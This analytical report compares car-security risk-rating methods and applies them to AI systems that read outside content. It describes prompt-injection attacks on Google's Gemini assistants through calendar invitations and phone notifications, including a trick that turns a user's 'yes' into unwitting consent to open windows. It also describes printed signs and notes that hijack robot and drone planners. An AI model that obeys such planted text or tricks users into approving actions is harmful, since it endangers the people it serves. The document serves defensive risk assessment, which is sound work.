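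Attack potential requires more assumptions, and the points here are only illustrative. Suppose an expert needs up to six months to find the flaw, write the exploit and work out the lamp messages (17 points for time and 6 for expertise). A spare unit provides all the necessary information (0), a laptop is enough equipment (0), and the attacker has to get within range of the right car (4). The total is 27, so feasibility is very low. If someone published the exploit, a merely proficient attacker could reproduce it within a week (1 for time and 3 for expertise). With the other scores unchanged, the total would drop to 8, and feasibility would be high.

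| Approach | Assumption | Score | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Adjacent | None | Medium | 4 |
| CVSS | Low complexity, no pairing | 2.84 | Medium | 4 |
| CVSS | High complexity, no pairing | 1.62 | Low | 3 |
| Attack potential | Attacker has to find the flaw | 27 | Very low | 2 |
| Attack potential | Exploit already published | 8 | High | 5 |

The attack-potential result changes from 2 to 5 although the car is the same. Most of the difference comes from elapsed time, which scores 4 points for up to a month and 17 for up to six months. Breier and Hou recommend rating hardware attacks for a follower who repeats a known method, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and methods become public in that time. The same argument seems to apply to a Bluetooth flaw that the manufacturer cannot be sure of patching in every car.

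None of this would change the final risk value if the attacker could get the same result through the navigation unit's cellular interface. That path rates high when judged by attack vector alone, which gives a risk value of 5, and the path with the highest rating determines the final value.

### Why physical access always rates very low

The vector-based approach defines every path that requires physical access as having very low feasibility. Breier and Hou show that the CVSS approach also always rates these paths very low. The weight for a physical vector is 0.20, and the other three weights multiply to at most 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.556. E is therefore at most 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91, which is below the 1.05 limit for very low. Design decisions cannot change this rating, so a secret key that anyone can read through an open debugging port gets the same rating as a key inside a chip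 that specialists have tested against physical attack.

The risk value is then 2 for severe impact and 1 for anything less. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly act on risks of 3 and above, so neither approach would lead such a company to close the port. In the standard's example, assurance levels also depend on the attack vector, so a physical path gets the least rigorous level available for its impact.

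A low rating makes some sense because an attacker who has to touch each car cannot easily attack thousands. But one unit can contain a secret that works on many others. Breier and Hou cite a 2016 study in which researchers used standard programming tools to read master keys from the control units of one manufacturer group. With those keys, they could clone a car's remote control after intercepting a single radio signal. An attacker can buy a unit of the same type on the parts market and work on it for as long as necessary. The UN regulation's list of threats includes key extraction and leftover debugging ports, so manufacturers have to consider such attacks even if their method can only rate them "very low".

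The ceiling affects published methods too. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022), for example, proposes rating attack paths under the standard by their CVSS exploitability score. *ACTISM* (2024), another car study, avoids the ceiling by using a fuller CVSS score, which rates one of its physical-access threats as medium. The exploitability formula alone would give that threat 0.67, or very low. However, the fuller score is a poor solution because it already includes the harm the attack does, so an analyst who then combines it with an impact rating counts that harm twice.

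Attack potential has no such ceiling because the need for physical contact adds points only if it makes access harder to get. Breier and Hou rated several hardware attacks on units without special protection, using values they derived from published attacks. Three of their ratings are below.

| Hardware attack | First attacker, own or spare unit | Follower, own or spare unit | Follower, someone else's car |
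|---|---|---|---|
| Read memory through an open debugging port | 4, high | 3, high | 13, high |
| Disturb the supply voltage to get past an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 18, medium |
| Disrupt a software check with an electromagnetic pulse | 27, very low | 11, high | 21, low |

The open port correctly rates high in every column. The electromagnetic attack can receive any of the four ratings, depending on who the attacker is and whether someone has already published the method. For example, it rates medium for a follower who works in a repair shop. With major impact, its risk value ranges from 1 to 4. The approach can therefore recognise a dangerous physical attack, but an analyst who wants a low number can choose assumptions that produce one.

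Breier and Hou propose rules to limit that freedom. The analyst should rate the attack for a follower, assume the attacker has the widest access of anyone who could cause the damage, and give a component no credit for resisting attack until there is evidence that it does. On an example gateway, all seven physical paths had a risk value of 1 or 2 under the vector and CVSS approaches, but five rose to 4 or 5 under the proposed rules. The gateway and its impact ratings were assumptions, so the example only illustrates how much the choice of method matters.

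Breier and Hou's review of ten published hardware attacks is firmer evidence. All ten succeeded, and all needed physical access, so both approaches would have rated all of them very low. In eight cases the attacker obtained a secret or software shared by many units, or defeated a check that a unit's other protections depended on. The review shows that the automatic rating can be badly wrong, but it cannot measure how often, because Breier and Hou chose the cases deliberately and included only successes.

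### Reachability, input complexity and physical authority

Reachability is explicit in all three approaches, and it is the only factor in the vector approach. In the CVSS formula it appears as V and partly as P and U, since needing privileges or a user's help limits who can attack. In the attack potential approach it is mainly the window of opportunity, which analysts understand in very different ways. The vector categories suit radio links and connectors better than cameras, and it isn't obvious which vector fits a printed sign that a delivery robot reads from across the street.

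The vector approach does not account for input complexity. A key fob receiver and a Bluetooth stack are both adjacent and both rate medium, although Valasek and Miller considered the key fob a much smaller attack surface. Attack complexity in the CVSS formula measures how many obstacles the attacker faces, not how complex the input is. A component that accepts very varied input may well have low attack complexity, because there are more places to look for a flaw. Attack potential can reflect input complexity through effort, because a flaw that is easier to find takes less time and expertise. But the analyst has to guess the size of the effect, since none of the five factors measures the amount of code or the variety of input. Salfer and Eckert's metric was an attempt to do so.

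A component's physical authority, meaning its power to move things, affects only the impact rating, through the damage scenarios. The advantage is that an easy attack on a reading light cannot outrank an equally easy one on the brakes. But physical authority counts only where the analyst has thought of a harmful use for it and written that down. A headlamp switch has few such uses, while an agent that can combine driving, unlocking and sending messages in any order has far more, and the risk values will not include any that the analyst fails to imagine.

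## What did the car standard show when applied to an AI assistant?

Google's Gemini assistants can read a user's email and calendar, open apps on an Android phone and operate connected devices in the home. They therefore take in text from strangers and have some control over physical devices. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked three of these assistants (the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant) and rated the results with a procedure adapted from ISO/SAE 21434. They concluded that 73 percent of the threats posed a high to critical risk. The attacks worked on the live product, which is good evidence that the attack paths existed. The ratings are weaker evidence because most follow from a few judgements about harm.

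### From a calendar invitation to the windows

Each assistant has an orchestrator, here a language model, that plans how to answer a request and passes parts of the work to specialised agents. The Calendar agent can list, add and delete events. The Home agent operates devices such as lights, thermostats and locks, and the Utilities agent opens apps and web addresses on the phone. Google had restricted the system so that only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's working context stayed private, so the orchestrator received only the agent's output.

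The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions for the model in its title. When the victim asked the assistant about upcoming events, the Calendar agent fetched the titles, as intended, and passed them to the orchestrator. The instructions were to wait until the victim said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then use the Home agent. When the victim said it, the orchestrator started the Home agent itself, so neither restriction blocked the attack. The delay helped the attack get past Google's existing safeguards. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had first demonstrated the delay technique against Gemini in 2024, according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025).

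In the demonstration that Wired describes, the lights went out in a Tel Aviv apartment, a boiler came on, and motorised shutters rolled up at four windows, which the paper calls opening the windows. Other attacks had no physical effect but made the assistant read out abuse, delete a calendar event, stream the user's video over Zoom or send the titles of six meetings to an outside server. Some used the subject line of an email instead of an invitation. The researchers ran all these experiments on their own accounts.

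The paper describes no separate experiment for three of its 14 threats. It relies on Rehberger's earlier work for disinformation, and it presents phishing and an email worm (an attack that sends itself to the victim's contacts) as extensions of attacks that worked.

### Four kinds of harm and six scores

Nassi and colleagues assessed the risk to a private user rather than to a manufacturer. They kept the standard's four categories of impact but used five levels: negligible, minor, moderate, severe and critical. The overall impact is the worst of the four ratings. A critical financial impact is a loss of more than $10,000. A critical privacy impact is the theft of emails or passwords, or live recording of the user. A safety impact is critical only if it could be fatal, as when someone hijacks a moving car. The safety scale also includes mental health, so an assistant that reads out abuse is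 rated moderate, the same as one that switches on a boiler.

Likelihood is the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. Five correspond to the factors in the standard's attack-potential approach, and the sixth is how much the user has to do.

| Factor | 3 points | 0 points | Score for most attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone | Tools that only threat actors own | 3 |
| Expertise | Layman | Group of data scientists | 2 |
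| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 |
| Knowledge | Public | The assistant's implementation | 2 |
| Preparation time | Under a day | Up to a year | 3 |
| User interaction | None | Extensive, such as typing in details | 2 |

These scores are for an attacker who has roughly the skills of a computer science graduate, knows the victim's email address and waits for a routine request, such as a summary of the week's meetings. The mean is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, which is "very likely" because it is at least 2.4. The lower bands are "likely" (1.8 to 2.4), "moderately likely" (1.2 to 1.8), "unlikely" (0.6 to 1.2) and "very unlikely" (below 0.6).

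The scale is reversed from the standard's, so a higher score here means an easier attack. The bigger change is that all the factors have equal weight. Lowering one factor from 3 to 0 reduces the mean by 0.5, and each band is 0.6 wide, so no single obstacle can lower the rating by more than one step. If an attack needed the assistant's confidential implementation but otherwise scored the same, its mean would be 2.17 and it would still be rated "likely".

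"Likely" is also misleading, because the six scores estimate how easy the attack would be for someone who tried it. The standard's own term, "feasibility", is clearer. Andy Wen, a security director at Google, told Wired that no malicious hackers had exploited these flaws and that real prompt-injection attacks were "exceedingly rare", which is compatible with a rating of "very likely".

None of the scores reflects how reliably the model follows the injected text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which re-examines the Zoom attack, points out that a question about the calendar may activate the attacker's text but isn't guaranteed to. An attack that worked once in 50 attempts would get the same likelihood rating as one that worked every time. This omission is serious because a learned component may follow a piece of text on one occasion and not on the next.

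The final risk comes from a matrix:

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor impact | Moderate impact | Severe impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

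### The 14 ratings

| Threats | Impact | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming the user's video, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Very likely | Critical |
| Phishing | Critical | Likely | Very high |
| Stealing meeting details | Severe | Very likely | Very high |
| Reading out abuse, switching on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | Moderate | Very likely | High |
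| Spam, deleting or adding events, downloading a file | Minor | Very likely | Medium |
| Disinformation | Negligible | Very likely | Low |

Ten of the 14 threats are high or worse, which is 71 percent, not 73. The 73 percent figure probably comes from counting rows in the paper's summary table, where 11 of 15 are high or worse. The table gives video streaming two rows, one for the attack by invitation and one for the attack by email. The paper is also inconsistent about the impact of disinformation, which is minor in the text but negligible in the table. A minor impact would make its risk medium.

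Neither percentage is a good measure of how dangerous the assistants were overall, because the researchers chose which threats to list and some of those threats overlap. For example, the worm is the email theft plus a way to spread.

Thirteen of the 14 threats have the same likelihood rating because they all start with text in something the attacker shares, so the threats' order depends almost entirely on impact. The exception is phishing, which scores 0 for user interaction because the victim has to type in personal details. This lowers its mean to 2.17 and its risk from critical to very high.

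Google's Wen disputed one of the conditions for the attacks, saying that Nassi and colleagues had changed the default settings for who can add invitations to a calendar. They replied that some of the attacks had used email subjects or document titles instead. In the paper, they acknowledge that the calendar settings determine whether a stranger's invitation appears, but they expect most people to keep the default.

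The scores for documents are also questionable. The user-interaction scale gives only 1 point when an attack depends on the user asking about recent Google Docs, yet the paper treats attacks through shared documents as if they scored 2.

Any such correction would lower the likelihood rating, because these attacks have exactly 15 of the 18 possible points, the minimum for "very likely". But the same ten threats would still be rated high or worse even if an analyst took four points off every threat's total.

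The impact ratings make much more difference. Every threat with a critical impact, including opening a window, is rated that way because of privacy. Nassi and colleagues rated the safety impact of an open window as severe, since a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact as critical, since someone could photograph the residents at home. A threat's overall impact is its worst rating, so opening a window ranks level with stealing emails. If only safety counted, opening a window would be the sole top threat, with a very high risk, and stealing emails would fall to low risk. An analyst who wants to know which physical actions are most dangerous needs the safety ratings on their own.

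The window's critical privacy rating fits the shutter demonstration in the apartment better than its severe safety rating does. A raised shutter exposes the residents to view much as an open window does, but it helps a burglar less.

The list omits door locks, although the Home agent can operate them and the paper's possible attackers include a burglar who wants to unlock a door. An unlocked door would presumably be at least as bad for safety as an open window.

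### How much would defences help?

Nassi and colleagues also estimated the residual risk, the risk that remains after a manufacturer adds protections. They assumed five protections used together: keeping each agent's context separate, checking inputs and outputs against fixed rules, comparing what the assistant would do with and without outside data, asking the user to confirm actions that involve outside data, and preventing one request from setting off a series of tools.

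They reasoned that an attacker would need advanced AI expertise (1 point), a cluster of graphics processors (1), detailed knowledge of the defences (0) and several months of preparation (0) to defeat these defences. The window of opportunity would still score 3 and the user's part 2. The mean is (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17, which is rated "unlikely". Six threats would then have a medium risk, four a low risk and four a very low risk.

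The limit for "unlikely" is 1.2, so the result depends on a single point. If the attacker needed one server with a graphics processor instead of a cluster, the equipment score would be 2, the mean would be 1.33 and the rating would be "moderately likely". All six medium risks would become high under the paper's scores. (Phishing would stay at medium if it kept its earlier 0 for user interaction.)

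The researchers based these scores on their own judgement and did not test the defences. They also gave all five classes of attack the same scores, although the defences against each class differ. For example, all five defences apply when text in a calendar sets off the Home agent, but only the limit on series of tools applies when the text misuses the Calendar agent's own tools. The researchers still scored the second attack as just as hard.

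Part of the improvement may come from assuming a different attacker. Less than a day of preparation fits what Breier and Hou call a follower, while several months fits a first attacker. For a follower who could reuse a published method within a day, the change in the preparation score alone would raise the mean from 1.17 to 1.67, and the worst risks would be high again. But Google runs the assistant on its own servers and can block a published method for every user at once, so a follower would have less time than when attacking an unpatched Bluetooth unit in a car.

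### Google's fixes and the attacks that followed

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix them. In its 26 June statement for the paper, Google said it had expanded user confirmations for sensitive actions, including control of devices, tightened its handling of web addresses, and added a classifier that filters out malicious instructions. It also said it had rerun the original attacks with many variations and was satisfied that the defences worked, but it gave no success rates. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them working.

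Or Yair, one of the three researchers, then tried to get past the new defences and described the results in *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), published by his employer, the security company SafeBreach. This time the attacker's text arrived in a phone notification, which any messaging app can produce, and reached the model when the user asked the voice assistant to read out new messages.

The old delayed instruction failed every time, so Google's fix had worked against it. By trial and error, Yair found that the assistant would still open a window if it had first asked the user for permission and the user had said yes. He inferred that a security check compared the user's reply with the assistant's last output. He therefore made the assistant ask for permission in a way the user would not notice. It asked either in a language the user probably did not speak or in the text of a link, which the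 voice assistant displayed but did not read aloud. The assistant then asked a harmless question in English, and the user's "yes" to that question counted as consent to open the window.

With this method, Yair could again control windows, a boiler and lights. He could also store false information in the assistant's long-term memory and schedule a recurring task, which had failed in the earlier study. He could start a Zoom video stream through a web address that Google considered safe and that redirected the phone to the app, although he simulated the redirect on his test device.

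The notification attack can be used to check the estimate of residual risk. The last column below gives an illustrative scoring that comes from neither source. It assumes that Yair counts as an expert and that the work took him months, both of which lower the score. SafeBreach mentions no special hardware or inside knowledge, and an attacker needs only a way to message the victim, which is comparable to knowing an email address.

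| Factor | Original attacks | Estimate with defences | Notification attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| User interaction | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 1.17 | 1.83 |
| Likelihood | Very likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Risk of opening a window | Critical | Medium | Very high |

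Even on these cautious assumptions, the risk is two levels above the estimate. The comparison is not a strict test, because Google's defences differed from the five in the paper. For example, one of the five compares the assistant's behaviour with and without outside data, and neither Google's statement nor SafeBreach mentions such a check. But Google had blocked the use of tools in series and required confirmation, and Yair got past both defences without a cluster of processors or access to Google's code.

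Yair reported the method to Google on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement. On 14 November, Google confirmed that an improved classifier had stopped it.

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed another attack through a calendar invitation. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the attacker's text in the event's description made the assistant summarise the user's private meetings in a new event. In many companies' calendar configurations, the attacker could open that event and read the summary, according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). The user saw only a normal reply that the time slot was free. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

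Filtering web addresses would not have stopped this attack, because the information left through the calendar itself. The attack also clearly shows that one impact rating was too low. Nassi and colleagues had rated adding calendar events as a minor impact with negligible consequences for privacy, because they were thinking of a missed or imaginary meeting. Miggo used the same action to steal meeting details, which is a severe impact on Nassi and colleagues' scale and, with the usual likelihood score, a very high risk.

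## Who can reach a learned component, and through what?

The researchers who attacked Gemini through invitations and notifications wrote text that Google's own software delivered to the model. They didn't need to go near a victim's phone or break into an account.

For cars, distance was a reasonable measure of who could reach a component. A tyre-pressure receiver responds only to radio signals that arrive at its antenna, so a range of one metre excludes almost everyone. But when a learned component reads content, the software around it fetches material from elsewhere and adds it to the prompt. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages, emails and social media comments as places where an attacker can hide instructions. The attacker can be on another continent, as long as something causes the model to read the content.

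Checking who is at the other end of a connection gives limited protection, because that party may pass on content written by others. Suppose the delivery robot's server asks a map service about the side entrance of number 14, and the reply includes a note that a member of the public added. The server can verify that the reply came from the map service, but it can't determine from this who wrote the note or why.

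Even for a printed object, it isn't obvious whether to measure the camera's distance from the object or from the person who wrote the text on it. Someone could have a sentence printed on a thousand takeaway bags, and some of those bags would end up in front of a robot's camera without the writer ever visiting the street.

### Twelve places where an attack can begin

Liu and colleagues sort attacks by the first trust boundary compromised, which is a better starting point than distance. They applied this rule to 58 records of attacks on embodied agents (agents with a body, such as robots and drones) and related systems, collected up to 15 August 2026. The resulting taxonomy has twelve attack surfaces in five layers, and the examples in the third column apply it to the delivery robot.

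| Layer | Attack surface | What the attacker changes first | Records, of 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Model, data and supply chain | Training data or a downloaded model | 16 |
| External information | User instruction | The dispatcher's typed task | 15 |
| External information | Context and memory | A map service's reply or a stored note | 2 |
| External information | Physical semantic environment | A real sign, screen or label | 10 |
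| External information | Perception and sensors | The camera image or distance reading itself | 29 |
| External information | World state and localisation | The robot's recorded position | 4 |
| Cognition and decision | Reasoning and internal representations | The model's intermediate steps | 12 |
| Cognition and decision | Task planning and goals | The plan | 17 |
| Cognition and decision | Action, code, tool and skill interfaces | A tool call, such as a request to release a lock | 29 |
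| Infrastructure and collaboration | Middleware, network and external services | A message between server and robot | 6 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Communication between robots | Another robot's report | 4 |
| Physical execution and availability | Execution control | A motor command or stop signal | 5 |

The rule separates an attack's entry point from the damage it does. If a malicious instruction from a user leads to a dangerous tool call, the attack belongs under user instruction, because that is where the attacker needed access. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model, belongs under the supply chain even if an object in the street later triggers it. For a backdoor, an analyst has to ask both who could have altered the training data and who can now show the robot the trigger.

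The counts are less useful for this purpose because one attack can involve several surfaces. They add up to 149, or about 2.6 surfaces per record. The survey discusses RoboPAIR, for example, in connection with user instructions, planning and action interfaces. So the 29 records for action interfaces don't mean that 29 attacks began there. Liu and colleagues also warn that the number of papers measures researchers' interest, not danger.

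The low count for context and memory deserves particular caution, since it probably reflects the survey's focus on agents with bodies. This surface includes retrieved documents and tool replies, the same kind of route that the calendar attacks used. An attack through memory can also have lasting effects, because a robot that stores a false note may retrieve it in many later tasks.

The survey's distinction between true text in the scene and false sensor readings also matters for reach, because putting words in front of a camera is easier than corrupting what it records. Some cases are hard to classify. Text projected onto a camera's lens is readable, but it also interferes with the sensor. A stranger's shouted order resembles a sign, because it is real speech that the microphone records correctly. However, the survey's examples of the semantic environment are all visual, and it lists speech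 commands under user instruction. An analyst could still group overheard speech with signs, since the speaker has no authority to set the task.

### What happened when agents read signs

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs against three agents. The attacker in their threat model can only show the vehicle readable text, and cannot touch it, break into its software or alter its camera feed. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the agent's system prompt (its developer's standing instructions) and can query the model beforehand. A program searched for wording and colours that worked across a set of images, and the researchers then tried the resulting signs on images not used in the search.

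One agent had to choose the safer of two rooftops for a drone's emergency landing. Another had to decide how a car should behave, for example when pedestrians were crossing in front of it. The last, a drone, had to find a particular police car. The researchers ran each agent with GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5, a much smaller open model. The table shows the percentage of new images on which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

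| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Tracking | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |

The columns without a sign matter because InternVL2.5 often made the mistake the attacker wanted even when no sign was present. In the driving task, the sign added only 18 percentage points. The best result in the paper's tables is 92.5 percent, for tracking on images that the search had used. The conclusion rounds this to 93 percent, but the introduction gives 95.5 percent, which doesn't match the tables.

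The researchers also tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its way, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o told the vehicle to proceed in 4 percent of cases. This rose to 88 percent with a sign on the blocking vehicle and 92.5 percent with a sign beside the route. The corresponding rates for InternVL2.5 were 17, 54 and 42 percent. The rates appear to come from photographs taken with the vehicle's camera, so they measure commands, not collisions. In one example, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision but told the vehicle to proceed because of the sign.

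A landing test in a flight simulator came closer to a complete attack, because the drone's view kept changing as it moved. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but a sign on the other roof diverted it in 92 percent of runs.

Those signs took considerable preparation. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) used 20 short notes and no automated search for better wording. They photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, put a printed note below the baskets, and asked three models to plan a robot arm's next action. No arm carried out the plans. They tested each note in three layouts with three versions of the command, and repeated every combination ten times.

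The attacks succeeded in 27.0 percent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent with Qwen3-VL-32B. A neutral note wishing the reader a nice day and notes that looked like ordinary workplace labels never produced the result the attacker wanted. Notes written as if they came from the system, the operator or a safety procedure succeeded in 57 to 80 percent of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command.

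Whether the notes worked also depended on how the user worded the command. Notes that replaced the sorting rule always failed when the command named only a destination. When the command spelled out the rule, they worked in 38 percent of trials on Gemini and 20 percent on GPT-4o.

Ma and colleagues suggest that attacks through the environment can keep working across models and software updates. Their results with notes support this only in part. A note presented as an operator override succeeded in 80 percent of trials on average across the three models, but another note worked every time on Gemini under two of the commands and never on the other models.

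Qwen rejected about four in five of the notes its reasoning mentioned, according to figures from Samarakoon and colleagues, compared with two in five for Gemini and fewer than one in four for GPT-4o. Qwen followed the note in about 90 of 1,800 trials, and in 20.2 percent of the remaining 1,710, or about 345, it mentioned the note and rejected it. These figures contradict the researchers' claim that Qwen always complied when its reasoning mentioned the note, and that its low compliance rate was due to inattention. A more conspicuous sign may therefore help an attacker less than they expect.

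Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, tested requests for more harmful actions, such as damaging objects or injuring living things. They overlaid text on images from a household simulator rather than using physical signs. Across 3,957 malicious instructions, the attack's success rate ranged from 75 percent for Qwen3-VL to 21 percent for Claude 3.5, as judged by GPT-4o. The rate was almost the same for text on walls (74 percent) and on the ground (75 percent).

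In the same study, unrefined malicious instructions succeeded in 29 percent of cases when the researchers gave them directly to the model, and in 57 percent when they appeared in the scene. The difference may exist because developers have trained models more heavily to refuse typed requests. The rates may also be high because Li and colleagues define this attack for an agent that has no instruction from its user, so nothing competes with the text in the scene.

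The position of text within the prompt can also matter, as it did in Nagaraja and colleagues' kitchen simulation. When they gave a notice to the first robot, the second carried out some of the attacker's actions in every run, but when they gave it to the second, the first never did. In a team of three, a notice given to the first robot affected each of the others in 60 percent of runs, while one given to the last affected neither. These rates are upper bounds, and most conditions had only five runs.

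They explain that the model chooses the first robot's action before it encounters the second robot's notice. This seems wrong, because both robots' observations are in one prompt, and a language model processes the whole prompt before it starts to answer. A likelier explanation is that the model tends to assign most of the destructive work to the second robot anyway, as it did in their data even when both robots received the notice.

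The channel also limited how complicated an attack could be. Notices in the observations achieved 63 percent of the steps in a two-step attack but only 15 percent in a four-step one. Text in the task description achieved an average of 45 percent of the steps in the four-step attack, probably because the planning module reads the task description but not the observations.

The models in these four studies are older than the leading systems of late 2026, so the rates may not hold for current models. The studies are better evidence that a stranger's text can reach a planner and change its decisions without a break-in.

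### Rating a printed sign by the car standard

Suppose someone tapes a sign to a lamp post on the delivery robot's route, and the sign makes the robot drive into a crossing at the wrong moment. The impact is severe. The feasibility ratings below are illustrative and use the car standard's example values, with the same assumed CVSS boundaries as before.

An analyst might choose the physical vector because a sign has to be put up by hand. The vector approach then gives very low feasibility, as does the CVSS approach, since E can be at most 0.91. The risk value is 2, so a company that acts only on values of 3 and above would do nothing.

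But the attacker never touches the robot, so the adjacent vector is arguably a better fit. The sign has to be within view, much as a Bluetooth device has to be within range. If the attack has low complexity and needs neither privileges nor help from a user, it gets the same ratings as the Bluetooth flaw that worked without pairing, with an E of 2.84, medium feasibility and a risk value of 4. If the same words appeared on an advertising screen and the attacker had bought the slot online, the analyst could even choose the network vector, which would raise E to 3.89 and feasibility to high.

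Scoring by attack potential gives a different result. Making a simple sign takes less than a day (0 points) and requires no expertise (0), no secret knowledge (0) and only standard equipment (0). The robot passes regularly, so the window of opportunity is rated "easy" (1). The total is 1 point, and any total up to 13 counts as high feasibility.

A sign like those in the *CHAI* study would take more effort. If an expert (6) spends up to a month (4), uses restricted information about the system prompt (3), and has the same easy access (1) and standard equipment (0), the total is 14, which is medium feasibility by a single point. Copying a published sign would bring the total back to about 1 point, if the sign worked on this robot's model.

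| Approach | Assumption | Score | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | Physical | None | Very low | 2 |
| Vector | Adjacent | None | Medium | 4 |
| CVSS | Physical | 0.91 | Very low | 2 |
| CVSS | Adjacent | 2.84 | Medium | 4 |
| CVSS | Network, through a screen | 3.89 | High | 5 |
| Attack potential | Simple sign | 1 | High | 5 |
| Attack potential | Optimised sign | 14 | Medium | 4 |

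The vector categories are based on the assumption that the attacker's position relative to the hardware determines what the attacker can do. When a robot reads a sign, the sign's author, the text and the robot can all be in different places, and the analyst has to decide which distance to use. Anyone applying these categories to a component that reads content should at least rule out the physical label when the attacker doesn't need to touch the system.

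Attack potential is safer to borrow because it has no fixed penalty for physical objects. It still needs a rule that the window of opportunity means access to places where the component will read the attacker's content, not access to the component itself. Otherwise an analyst could give the sign 10 points because the robot is kept in a locked depot at night. Even with that rule, attack potential, like the ratings of Google's assistants, doesn't account for how often the model obeys the attacker. A simple sign gets 1 point whether the robot's planner obeys as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash or as rarely as Qwen3-VL-32B.

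### False signals and the equipment they need

Attacks on sensor signals are the largest group in the external-information layer, with 29 of the 58 records. Many of them target vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into movements. These models may not produce a written plan that anyone could check.

Printed adversarial patches are a prominent method of attack. Ma and colleagues describe one, UPA-RFAS, that draws a model's attention away from the objects in its task and can work on several kinds of robot. They also describe FreezeVLA, which uses altered images to make a model stop acting. This would be enough for an attacker who wants to halt a robot in the middle of a crossing.

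Other work targets the physical sensors directly. Liu and colleagues list *Phantom Menace*, a study of physical sensor attacks on vision-language-action models, and RIPA, which covers text recognition, speech and lidar (laser ranging). Burbano and colleagues cite a 2025 study of how realistic lidar spoofing is against a fast-moving, distant vehicle. A false reading can change the robot's movement, which changes the next camera view, so a small error can grow over several steps.

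Researchers have tested these attacks more thoroughly on digital images than in the real world, so there is less physical evidence than the number of papers suggests. An attack on a real robot has to work despite changes in angle, distance and lighting, and despite the camera's automatic exposure. Liu and colleagues record the attacker's access and any physical validation for each attack, but not equipment or cost. The comparison below is therefore an estimate based on how the sensors work, using the equipment categories from the attack-potential approach.

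| Target and method | What the attacker needs on site | Equipment points |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, true text | A printed sign | 0 |
| Camera, adversarial patch | A printed pattern, designed beforehand on a computer | 0 |
| Camera, interfering light | A lamp, laser or projector with a line of sight | 0 to 4 |
| Microphone, audible speech | A voice or loudspeaker | 0 |
| Microphone, sound people can't hear | An ultrasonic transmitter | 4 |
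| Lidar, false distance readings | A laser with electronics that match the sensor's timing | 4 to 7 |

Lidar is among the harder sensors to deceive because it measures distance by timing the reflections of its own light. A false reflection has to arrive at the right moment and from the right direction, which is difficult when the lidar is on a moving robot. Interfering with a camera can be much simpler, since any strong light can spoil an image, although making the model detect one particular thing is harder.

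Equipment alone doesn't change the rating much. Bespoke equipment scores 7, well below 13, so an attack that scored 0 on everything else would still have high feasibility. Skill, preparation and access account for most of the difference. If lidar spoofing takes an expert (6) up to a month (4) with moderate access to a moving target (4) and public information (0), the total is 18 with specialised equipment, which is medium feasibility, and 21 with bespoke equipment, which is low. The simple sign has high feasibility. The vector approach would give both attacks the same rating if the analyst classed both as adjacent.

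An attacker can leave a sign or patch in place, where every robot that passes will see it. Someone who spoofs a lidar usually has to be there with the equipment and aim it at one robot at a time.

### What a reachability scale should record

A scale for learned components could replace distance with who can write the content, how it reaches the component, and whether the user has to do anything. The table lists these for several routes from this and earlier examples.

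| Route | Who can author the content | How it reaches the model | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a home assistant | Anyone who knows the address | The assistant fetches it from the inbox | Ask a routine question |
| Public note on a map | Anyone who can edit the map | A tool returns it | Nothing beyond setting the task |
| Street sign | Anyone who can put text in view | The camera records it correctly | Nothing |
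| False lidar reading | Someone with the equipment and a line of sight | The sensor produces a false measurement | Nothing |
| Report from another robot | Whoever controls or can mislead that robot | It enters a shared prompt | Nothing |
| Dispatcher's instruction | Anyone with a working login | It enters the task description | Nothing, if the attacker has the login |

The analyst should record the author as the widest group whose words can arrive by that route, including people who write into a service that the system trusts. An authenticated map service with public notes therefore counts as open to the public.

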